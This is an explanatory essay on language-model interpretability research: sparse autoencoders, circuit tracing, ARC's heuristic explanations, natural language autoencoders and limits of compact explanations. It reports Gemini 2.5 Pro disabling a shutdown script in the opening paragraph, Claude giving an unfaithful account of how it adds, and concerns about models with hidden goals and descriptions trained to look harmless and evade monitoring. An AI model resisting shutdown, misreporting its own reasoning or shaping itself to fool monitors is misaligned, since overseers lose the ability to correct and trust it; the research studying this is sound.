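In another case, Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model had been told to finish a series of math problems, but also to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by the conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt so that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This experiment supports the contrastive explanation that the model disabled the script rather than complying because the instructions left the priority unclear. The researchers reached this explanation without examining the model's activations.

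The team moved toward this approach because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing what a given amount of error meant. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but the classifiers mostly did not. Autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

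By giving up on a complete account, the program also gives up some assurance. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda hoped for methods that would pick up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. Taken literally, such methods would miss about one use in five. He also said he didn't see a realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want.

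A proxy task can also reward the wrong thing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every model that lies without writing this. They recommend that researchers keep looking for such gaps, which is good advice but works only if someone thinks of the gap.

One commenter on the announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that pressure to show results steers people away from such discoveries. The team accepts that this might be true and wants some researchers to keep doing open-ended work, though its members disagree about how many. They argue that researchers already find this work more appealing than its value justifies, so the next person should lean away from it. This argument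 is about how to divide people's time and does not show that complete explanations are impossible.

DeepMind continued to support its older tools, and the same month its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) made a comprehensive set of interpretability tools freely available for the Gemma 3 models. In later updates, which Josh Engels helped write, the team kept to simple methods. They found that very simple AI agents could reliably identify interesting differences in behavior between two models. They also traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, a training stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Engineers can use this kind of explanation to decide which training data to change, even though it doesn't make the resulting weights any easier to understand.

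Some of the 2026 work again studies the inside of the network, but at a high level. Anthropic's *Global workspace* describes a method called the J-lens, which finds, for every word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that word later. Researchers can then read a list of words at each layer. In later work on the method by Nanda and collaborators, the Chinese phrase for "what does this mean" appeared in the readout when Qwen3.6-27B processed ambiguous text, and steering the model away from the phrase changed how it responded to a pun about boiled eggs.

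### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, does not require people to understand the explanation. Its post *Competing with sampling* describes the aim of estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic. ARC plans to have an algorithm calculate this estimate from the explanation, which may be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible to people.

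The usual way to estimate how often a model does something is to run it on random inputs and count. This works poorly for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, researchers would need about 3 million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares the problem to opening a combination lock. Trying every combination is slow, but an X-ray might reveal that the first digit has to be 8, which on a four-digit lock cuts 10,000 combinations to 1,000.

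ARC's "heuristic explanations" rely on reasonable guesses where a proof would need certainty. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of how often 0 appears among the digits of π. Nobody has proved the answer, but treating the digits as random gives a best guess of one in ten.

The same reasoning works on a small piece of a network. Take a neuron that computes

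h = max(0, 3u + 4v)

where u and v vary independently from one input to the next, each following a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging h over 100 random inputs would typically give an answer that is off by about 0.3. Someone can do better by looking at the weights. The variances of independent quantities add up, so 3u + 4v has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. Replacing the negative half of a bell curve with zero leaves an average of about 0.4 standard deviations. The neuron's average is therefore about 1.99, and nobody had to run it.

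Now suppose someone notices that u and v are always equal. Then 3u + 4v equals 7u, its standard deviation is 7, and the average of h rises to 2.79. The first estimate treated u and v as independent because no one had pointed out a connection. ARC calls such reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it, which can't happen to a valid proof. For a whole network, the explanation would have to record every connection that matters, which is why it might be so long.

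ARC also has a standard for when an explanation is complete. Its method, surprise accounting, adds the bits in the explanation to the surprise that remains about the network's behavior given the explanation. This is close to adding L(M) and L(D|M), except that no human has to read M. In everyday work, according to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the researchers compare the error of their estimate with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing.

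In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC sets out the group's main conjecture that for anything people can estimate by random sampling, some method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a success for wide MLPs with random weights. An MLP is a plain layered network like the spam filter. ARC's method estimates the average output of these networks more accurately than sampling, without running them.

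This result is encouraging, but the case is a very favorable one, because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything and assuming independence is unlikely to miss much. The connections that matter for safety are the ones that training creates. ARC acknowledges in the same post that its methods must handle trained networks to be useful in practice, and it is working on this. One idea is to treat the trained weights as if they came from a more structured random process, whose description would be a compressed version of the weights. Much work remains. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each, offered as a challenge because nobody has fully explained them.

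### Explanations that AI systems write

People could also have an AI system do the long job of reading a network, and read only its report. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models at Anthropic to do this. The first turns another model's activations into ordinary text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The researchers rewarded both models when the rebuilt activations were close to the originals.

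Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses activations and rebuilds them, but its middle step is language, so nobody has to work out what each feature means. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the explanations were not insightful and the reconstructions were far off at first, but both improved with training. Anthropic has used the method when checking new models before release.

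Researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained. Suppose four activations are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Guessing their average of 5 every time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, for a total of 20. If the text lets the second model rebuild them as 4, 4, 6 and 7, the total falls to 5, so the text explains 75% of the variance. Anthropic reached about that figure in a run with 100,000 documents. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, a paper by outside researchers, reports 70% on a Qwen model with a fifth of the data. These results are good evidence that the text carries real information, though we can't tell from them which sentences carry it.

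Other researchers have trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. A person can then ask about one suspicious output without reading a general report.

### Whether this only moves the trust

The obvious objection is that people who couldn't trust a network now have to trust another network's account of it. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It examines earlier systems that describe activations in words, and the tests used to evaluate them. The describing model could do well on those tests without access to the activations, using only the input text and its own knowledge. In a new test designed to separate that knowledge from information in the activations, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model already knew.

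Suppose the input is "The capital of France is" and the describing model's output is "The network is thinking about Paris." This description is probably right, but anyone could have guessed it from the text. Such a guess would be wrong when the network is doing something unexpected, which is when a reader most needs an accurate description.

Rebuilding the activations is a partial answer. An invented description shouldn't help the second model rebuild them, so training discourages pure guesswork. But the score applies to the whole passage, so a false sentence can survive alongside several useful ones. The two models also train together, so they could in principle come to use words differently from how a human reader understands them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that people can't trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the describing model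 may make up the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

Stronger checks use cases where researchers already know the answer. For example, they can train a model to have a secret goal and see whether a colleague who doesn't know the goal can find it with the tool. The question-answering models have recovered facts and harmful tendencies that further training had put into a network but that appeared nowhere in its input, so a system that only guessed from the text would have had no evidence of them. Nanda and collaborators have also published WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions for testing how well such tools read the intermediate steps of a model's computation.

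Researchers can also edit a description, turn it back into activations and put those into the network. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Philipp Dubach notes that such edits changed the model's output in specific examples at Anthropic, which is evidence that the words in those examples corresponded to something the network was using. He also notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so an auditor should treat a repeated theme as a lead and confirm it some other way.

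These replies don't require anyone to trust the model that writes the descriptions. Even an unreliable model can be useful, because checking a claim is much easier than finding one. This works best for claims that people can test by experiment, and less well when a description leaves something out, because then there is no claim to test.

It could also stop working if developers used the descriptions to train the network itself. Sarkar observed that people always give explanations with some outcome in mind, and he imagined a future model adapting its explanations to keep users engaged. Dubach worries that a similar problem could arise more simply. If developers reward a network whenever the descriptions of its activations look harmless, training may produce activations that get harmless descriptions regardless of what the network then does.

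## How much of a language model's behavior readable parts account for

People who explain a network through circuits, features or written descriptions also need to know how much of its behavior the explanation accounts for. Since 2021, several research teams have tried to measure this in language models.

Researchers have disagreed about how much simple structure neural networks contain. In one online exchange, someone who had gone into biology expecting its systems to be fundamentally messy said they had turned out to be much less so. The same seemed to be true of neural networks, they said, because people who looked inside them kept finding fairly simple structure, though often not the structure they had guessed. Another researcher replied that this didn't match the interpretability work they had done or seen, and that it was unclear what finding a lot of simple structure would mean.

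### Prediction loss per kilobyte

The skeptic in that exchange suggested a measure: how much of a model's performance could people recover from a manual of a given length?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 50% and 4.6 nats if it was 1%. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

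In the skeptic's hypothetical example, a model with 100 billion weights has a loss of 2 nats, and a 300-kilobyte manual that people can understand is enough to predict text with a loss of 2.5 nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2 nats, and one that gave 8.2% would have a loss of 2.5. The manual would be half the length of a 100,000-word book. If each weight takes two bytes, the model would be almost 670,000 times the size of the manual.

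This measure combines the two terms of description length. The first is the manual's size, L(M), and the second is the extra half a nat per token needed to encode what the manual doesn't explain. Half a nat is about 0.72 bits, so the second term would come to about 90 kilobytes over a million tokens.

Nobody has written such a manual, and the skeptic doubted that a very short one was possible. If networks of a few hundred kilobytes can't get close to 2.5 nats, the manual would have to store the same abilities much more efficiently than weights do. Its readers' existing knowledge would help keep it short, but some of what a network does may take longer to describe because it is awkward to put into human terms. The skeptic thought the early work on circuits should make people less confident both that networks are completely unreadable and that reading them is easy.

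Most researchers measure one part of a model at a time. They replace the part with a simple program that does what their explanation claims, then see how much worse the model's predictions get. For comparison, they also disable the part, often by holding its output at its average value:

loss recovered = (loss with part disabled − loss with program) / (loss with part disabled − loss with original part)

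If the loss is 3.00 with the original part, 3.10 with the part disabled and 3.04 with the program, the explanation recovers 60%.

### Parts that looked simpler than they were

An early method for interpreting a neuron was to collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) by collecting top sentences for the same neurons from four datasets. The apparent patterns changed from one dataset to another. This was partly because sentences from each dataset occupied their own region of the model's activations, so the top sentences partly reflected which dataset they came from.

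This doesn't show that BERT has no readable parts. Testing on more data revealed the mistakes without supplying the right answers.

A similar doubt comes up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 written dialogue between skeptics and defenders of the field. The defenders' examples included a neuron that responds to French. A skeptic pointed out that models seem to have several such neurons, which can't all be doing the same job. Much of each neuron's usefulness to the model might therefore lie in the difference between "this is French" and what the neuron computes. A defender who had worked on the neuron agreed that its role was probably more nuanced, and that the study had tested it only on text from the European Parliament.

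The participants also disagreed about induction heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Quill" and the name "Ada" appears again, the head makes "Quill" more likely. Researchers had found heads that behave this way in models with up to 13 billion weights, and the heads seemed important to how models learn from the text in their input.

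A skeptic first guessed that "they do induction" explained less than 1% of what these heads contribute. When a defender asked what would happen if a strict induction program replaced the heads, the estimate rose to 10–20%, which matched earlier experiments. The defenders thought much of the rest might be variations, such as matching a longer phrase or choosing between two earlier continuations. If so, adding those variations would account for more of what the heads contribute but make the explanation longer.

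The defenders' best example was a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes that word less likely, which is called copy suppression. Restricting the head to this kind of behavior recovered 77% of its effect across ordinary text. A more specific account of how the head selects which words to suppress recovered only 30–40%.

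To find what the 77% didn't cover, the researchers filtered out the clear cases of copy suppression and looked at samples of text where the head still helped a lot. Most were near misses, such as a word the model had split into different tokens because there was no space before it. This is good evidence that the head does little besides copy suppression, but 77% is still the relevant figure for how the head does it.

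In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the circuit that a much larger language model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, uses to answer multiple-choice questions (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*). They found a group of heads that pass the letter of the right answer to the end of the text. The heads seemed to represent each option by its place in the list, so that B was "the second item". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation proved only partly right.

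Methods developed on small models also worked on Chinchilla, which not everyone had expected. But the circuit researchers found there covered only one narrow skill, and the explanation was incomplete even for that skill once the question format changed.

### How much a percentage is worth

The skeptics in the 2023 dialogue argued that even a high percentage can be misleading, because most of the improvement in a model's loss comes from easy things such as basic grammar.

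Suppose that guessing from word frequencies alone gives a loss of 7 nats and a leading model has a loss of 2, so there are 5 nats to explain. A small, old model with a loss of 3.2 recovers 76% of them but lacks most of the abilities that make the leading model interesting. An explanation that recovers 98% still has a loss of 2.1, and the remaining 0.1 may be the difference between one generation of models and the next. One participant estimated that anything below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, but said that the figure needed checking. They concluded that a useful explanation of a whole large model might need to recover about 99%.

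The defenders found this argument compelling but raised two objections. First, they thought the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came mostly from a few crucial places where one is right and the other is wrong, rather than from small improvements everywhere. An explanation could cover those places and still score badly on average. Second, some of the lost performance may come from the act of replacing part of the network rather than from flaws in the explanation. The replacement gives later parts activations that did not occur in training, and two heads that normally cancel each other out may stop doing so. Researchers could reduce this damage by retraining the rest of the model around the replacement.

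A skeptic answered that the damage may well come from errors in the explanation. Only retraining or a similar check can show whether it does. The defenders did not expect anyone to reach 99%. One defender thought of models as many dull rules of thumb that interact in complicated ways, and said they would be notably less optimistic about the field if it needed a score that high.

One participant proposed a test that would not credit an explanation for covering only the easy parts of a model's behavior. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and give the explanation to the small model. If the small model then closed 80% of the performance gap, the explanation must have captured something that only the large model had learned. Another suggestion was to measure how much computing power it would take to train an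 ordinary model to the same loss as the explanation.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

In 2024, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used that second scale to evaluate an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations. OpenAI's announcement described the features as "oft-interpretable patterns". When the researchers replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

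This drop in performance came from replacing a single layer. Replacing every layer would presumably reduce performance further, since each reconstruction would start from the errors of the one before it. Reconstruction error fell steadily as the dictionary grew, but the curve that best fit the results leveled off above zero.

Smaller networks had given higher figures. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, a dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer of neurons provides. A much larger dictionary, which used more features at once, recovered 94.5%. This suggests that a bigger dictionary leaves less out. But a one-layer model has few abilities, so the skeptics' argument about easy percentages applies to it too.

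Anthropic then studied Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the activations of a middle layer. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in those activations, using fewer than 300 features for an average token. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active in a large sample of text, leaving around 12 million that did.

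Claude could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Boroughs mentioned more often in the training text were more likely to have features. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

A large enough dictionary of features might recover what is missing, including the London boroughs for which no feature was found, but the computation required rises steeply because most concepts are rare. In a July 2024 note, Chris Olah compared features that current methods can't reach to dark matter, which makes up most of the matter in the universe but can't be seen with telescopes. He worried that a large part of what networks do might stay hidden.

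### Testing the dark matter

Engels and colleagues used Olah's term in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They examined autoencoders of different sizes that Google DeepMind had trained on its Gemma 2 models, and asked whether larger dictionaries would remove the errors.

If a dictionary has no feature for the borough of Croydon, its error on text about Croydon will include whatever the activations contain along the Croydon direction. A fixed weighted sum of the activations can measure that part. So if missing features cause most of the error, researchers should be able to predict the error from weighted sums of the activations.

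Sparse autoencoders break a language model's activations into parts that people can often read, but they leave some error. "Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" shows that a linear function of the activations can predict about half of this error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same pieces of text as smaller ones, which suggests that some text is hard for the whole method.

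The unpredictable half contained fewer unlearned features than the predictable half, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. Its size stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, so adding features alone would not remove it. It also accounted for its proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

These results are a problem for the view that researchers only need bigger dictionaries, but they don't show that half the error is unreadable in principle. The trouble could be how an autoencoder chooses which features are present, which it does in a single quick calculation. Engels and colleagues tried a slower, more careful method, which reduced the unpredictable part of the error only very slightly. Using the output of autoencoders at earlier layers reduced it more, so that part isn't completely fixed.

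Bigger dictionaries also create new problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several ways autoencoders fail. Features may never become active, or may duplicate one another. In a larger dictionary, a feature may also split into narrower ones, or stop responding to some of the cases they cover. For example, a feature for London boroughs may stop responding to Croydon once Croydon has its own feature. Anyone who reads the first feature as "London boroughs" will then be wrong about Croydon, even if the reconstruction is perfect. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts may also find different features, which adds to the worry that many explanations fit equally well.

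### A comparison with simpler methods

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These results helped turn the team toward pragmatic work. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* describes an attempt to detect users' requests for harmful information. The team compared linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's original activations, with classifiers that used an SAE's features.

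The probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from their training data. Classifiers that used several sparse features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, and those using only one did even worse. The researchers had expected a feature that stands for a real concept to keep working when the wording changed.

A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations. This result is more informative because the two probes were otherwise alike. Some of the model's information about harmful intent must have been in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

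Autoencoders trained on conversations, a more suitable kind of data, closed about half of the gap but still didn't beat the probe. This detection task shows that autoencoders can miss information that matters for an important use, and that an overall reconstruction score doesn't reveal the loss. They may miss more or less on other tasks.

### Tracing one answer at a time

The same month, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model reaches a particular answer. An autoencoder shows which features are present at one layer, but not how the model computes the features at the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's layers of neurons using a sparse set of features.

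The researchers replaced the neurons with these transcoders to make a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one and draw the result as an attribution graph. The graph runs from the words of the prompt, through features, to the next word. It also has error nodes, which represent everything the transcoders failed to reproduce. If a feature gets three units of input from other features and one from an error node, a quarter of its input has no readable source.

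For a small language model with 18 layers, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Error nodes correct the difference on each prompt, so the graph always ends in the original model's output, but they don't explain the difference. The graphs also take as given which earlier tokens each attention head attends to, so they explain little when that is the important step. Anthropic researchers later extended the method to explain part of why heads attend where they do, so further work can close at least some of this gap.

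Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a dictionary of 30 million features. They gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that even in these cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours.

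The method gave satisfying explanations for a quarter of the prompts, but the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the method explains. Defenders of the field can point out that nobody could previously trace any such answer in a commercial model. Critics can reply that the method didn't clarify three prompts in four. Neither side has a figure for how the success rate changes with more features or more effort.

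### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One of the prompts that worked was the sum 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95, and the graph showed two calculations happening in parallel.

One of them estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result in the low nineties. The other used only the last digits. It had what amounts to a memorized entry that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Both results are needed to determine the answer. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

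The researchers then asked Claude how it had done the sum. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Nothing in the graph matched this. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add by being trained to predict the right digits.

Claude's own explanation of its method was short and clear but unfaithful. The real method is also easy to follow, though few people would have guessed it. This supports the former biologist's view that simple structure exists but isn't the structure people expect. It also fits the evidence from Merullo and colleagues that arithmetic depends on specialized machinery. The digit features were also active in other settings that involve the same sum, such as working out the year a journal published a particular volume. One readable part can therefore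 account for several behaviors that look unrelated.

It is less clear how well this extends to other tasks. Adding two-digit numbers is unusually tidy, with a single right answer and a small set of cases. The graph for a question about law or medicine might involve far more features, with no neat way to group them.

### What a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) looks for a readable part of a model instead of trying to rebuild all of it. It presents the J-lens, a method that gives a list of words for each layer, and calls the set of representations the lens finds the J-space.

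Bownds (2026) reports in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that researchers find the readable parts with a lens, which measures how activations affect the model's eventual output and averages this effect over many contexts. Suppose that nudging a layer's activations in some direction raises the model's score for the word "rice" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three different texts. The average is 0.5, so the lens would link that direction with "rice". If another direction changes the score by 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1, the average is zero, even though that direction has a large effect in two of the three texts.

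These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a method based on averages suits concepts that a model can use in many settings better than parts whose effect depends on context. The context-dependent parts are the ones that make a network hard to divide.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that a language model has a small set of representations that it can report and use flexibly, while most of its processing goes on outside that set. The paper compares this to a division in the human brain, drawing on a theory of consciousness. People can describe, control and reason with only a small part of their brain's activity. While someone reads, for example, their brain adjusts their posture and breathing without their knowing.

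If they are right, the lens can reveal a lot about deliberate reasoning and still leave most of the computation unread. A better lens wouldn't change this, because it would only show more clearly what the model is ready to output. The J-space is also limited to part of the network, a band of intermediate layers according to Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Both are neuroscientists who work on the theory that inspired the J-space paper, and they discussed the findings with one of its authors while the work was still in progress, so their commentary isn't an independent test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is some evidence that the method works outside Anthropic's systems.

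The result implies that most parts of a model have no convenient label in words, which might discourage people who want to understand a model part by part. It may encourage people who want answers to particular questions, because they might learn much of what they need from a small readable space if the model's deliberate reasoning passes through it. That would depend on whether the model uses the space for the behavior in question, which can't be assumed. When Claude explained how it did addition, its description of carrying the 1 was fluent and easy to read but didn't come from the calculation.

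### Whether larger models are harder to read

Most of these measurements come from different models and use different scales, so comparing them doesn't show whether the readable share is rising or falling. Loss recovered, variance explained and the fraction of prompts that gave insight measure different things. For example, a reconstruction can explain most of the variance in a layer's activations and still miss the small part that a prediction depends on.

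Overviews of the field agree that readable parts account for only some of a language model's behavior. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write that most research addresses only fragments of reverse-engineering a network, such as finding a feature or a circuit, and that these don't provide a holistic understanding. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow and develop new kinds of reasoning that nobody can yet trace. The share of behavior that people can explain could therefore fall even while the methods improve.

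Guide Labs, a company that builds models to be readable from the start, reports a more hopeful trend in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026). It found that its larger models separated human-understandable concepts more cleanly and learned them more reliably. Training on more data brought the concepts closer to the ones people use. Guide Labs notes that this goes against the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

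The claim comes from Guide Labs, which has a product to promote, and it applies only to models designed to be readable. OpenAI's weight-sparse models were also designed to be readable, but keeping them so became hard beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so the trend may depend on the design. Guide Labs measured how well its models separate concepts, but much of a model's behavior could depend on how thousands of concepts interact, even if the model separates each one cleanly.

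## Whether what an explanation leaves out matters

An explanation of a language model can do well on average over ordinary text and still miss the few cases that matter most. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that compact explanations will miss these cases. They accept that identifying a model's core features can compress it a great deal, but they think this loses the long tail of edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Models need much of their complexity to handle these cases, and the risks often arise there too.

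A short explanation can include an exception if someone knows about it. One sentence about asthma was enough to stop hospitals from using a dangerous model. So the edge-case argument depends partly on whether explainers tend to notice exceptions.

### How explaining affects what people notice

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who has warned that explanation may do harm where exceptions are common. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) tested this idea in *The Hazards of Explanation* by asking 240 people to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own color, so people could learn the types by memorizing the colors. Each also had a feature that suited it to a cold or warm climate, such as heavy insulation. For half of the participants, every Dax suited cold places and every Kez suited warm ones. For the others, two of the ten vehicles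 broke this pattern in each round.

After each guess, participants saw the right answer and studied the vehicle for seven seconds. Some had to explain aloud why it might be that type, while others said whatever they were thinking. They continued until they had sorted all ten correctly or completed 15 rounds.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned more about climate and less about color, the only clue that always worked. When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did not significantly change how fast people learned.

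In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted this, either perfectly or with two exceptions. Explaining increased errors only when there were exceptions. The explainers still made more mistakes on the exceptions than the others did in the fifth and final round, although they had seen the right answers every time.

A researcher trying to work out what a neuron does is in a similar position to the explainers, and the BERT neurons whose apparent patterns changed with the dataset may reflect the same mistake. But the explainers had only seconds to study each item, while researchers can search for exceptions on purpose, as the copy suppression team did when it filtered out the clear cases. Williams and colleagues also note that ignoring exceptions sometimes helps people find a real pattern in noisy data. Their experiments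 are good evidence that explainers tend to overlook exceptions, but they don't show that a short explanation has to leave exceptions out.

### Explaining a model to someone who has to make a decision

The economists Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025) give a mathematical version of the edge-case argument in *Explaining Models*. They imagine someone who must choose one of a few actions, such as which areas to open to self-driving cars. How well each action turns out depends on a true model *f*, which turns inputs (such as road and weather conditions) into outputs. The decision maker can't understand *f* and has to rely on a simpler explanation of it.

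The set of possible true models, F, contains practically every function from inputs to outputs, however jagged. The set of intelligible models, Φ, is finite-dimensional, meaning that a fixed number of coefficients can specify any model in it. For example, Φ might contain all straight lines, which have two coefficients each.

An explainer, Γ, assigns an intelligible model to every true model. It has to leave a model alone if the model is already intelligible, and it has to be linear:

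Γ(λf + (1 − λ)g) = λΓ(f) + (1 − λ)Γ(g)

The explanation of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their explanations. An explainer that meets both conditions is a linear projection, so many different models can have the same explanation, just as different solid objects can cast the same shadow. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, is an explainer of this kind, and so are LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining AI models.

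Yang and colleagues first consider a decision maker who cares only about the average result. They prove that, for this decision maker, a least-squares explanation is as good as understanding *f* itself if inputs and outputs affect the result separately. The errors of a least-squares fit average to zero, so the explanation has the same average output as *f*. The theorem is limited, because the decision maker chooses one action for all inputs and so needs to know only the average output.

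The second main result is that, for a decision maker who wants to avoid the worst outcome on any input, an explanation from any such explainer is no better than none. A finite number of coefficients can fix a model's output at only finitely many inputs. At any other input, a model with the same explanation could give any output, however bad. Adding coefficients doesn't help, because inputs vary continuously and infinitely many always remain unfixed.

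### Two models with the same mean

Take a simpler case with a million equally likely inputs, numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. The output is the benefit of using the model on that input, and not using the model has a benefit of 0. Model A gives 1 on every input. Model B gives 1.001 on every input except the last, where it gives about −999. The mean of Model B is

1.001 − 1,000/1,000,000 = 1

If the explanation is only the mean, it is the same for both models. That is enough for anyone who cares about the average, since they can use either model. Anyone who cares about the worst case should use A, because its worst case is 1,000 higher than B's, but they can't tell from the explanation which model they have. They can't even assume that the worst case is no lower than −999, since other models with a mean of 1 do worse.

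Explaining Model B with a straight line isn't much better. The best-fitting line falls from 1.003 at one end to 0.997 at the other, and a harmless model whose outputs lay exactly on that line would have the same explanation.

The average-case result also fails if the explanation comes from a sample that doesn't quite match the inputs the model will meet. Yang and colleagues prove that however small the mismatch has to be, some mismatch of that size makes a least-squares explanation useless. Suppose a sample gives 0.1% of its weight to one input that almost never occurs in practice. If the model gives 100,900 on that input and −100 on all the others, the sample mean is

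0.999 × (−100) + 0.001 × 100,900 = 1

The true mean is about −100, but this example only works because outputs can be arbitrarily large. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, as probabilities do, the same mismatch can shift the mean by at most 0.002. The theorem about sampling is therefore only a weak objection to explanations of the average behavior of models with bounded outputs. A bound helps less in the worst case, because a single rare input can still produce the worst output allowed.

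Yang and colleagues also consider a decision maker who isn't sure which inputs will be common. If the possible mixes of inputs vary in more ways than the explanation has coefficients, explanation again doesn't help, even though the decision maker cares only about averages. Developers who release a model to the public are in a similar position because they can't know exactly how people will use it.

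### Ways around the worst-case theorem

The theorem assumes that the true model could be almost any function. Yang and colleagues point out that explanations can become useful again if theory rules out some functions, such as a theory that a treatment's effect never falls as patients get older. In the million-input example, suppose we know that the outputs for neighboring inputs never differ by more than 0.00001. The outputs can then vary by no more than 10 over the whole range, so a model with a mean of 1 can't fall below about −4, which rules out Model B.

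Nobody can assume that a neural network is this smooth, because tiny changes to an input can completely change the network's answer. The necessary theory would have to come from studying the network itself.

Linearity is another strong assumption, because it rules out reporting a model's worst output as an explanation. That report is short, anyone can understand it, and it is the summary a cautious decision maker would want most. Suppose two models each give −999 on one input, but on different inputs, and about 1 everywhere else. A half-and-half mixture of them has a worst output of about −499, but a linear explainer would have to report −999, the average of the two models' worst outputs.

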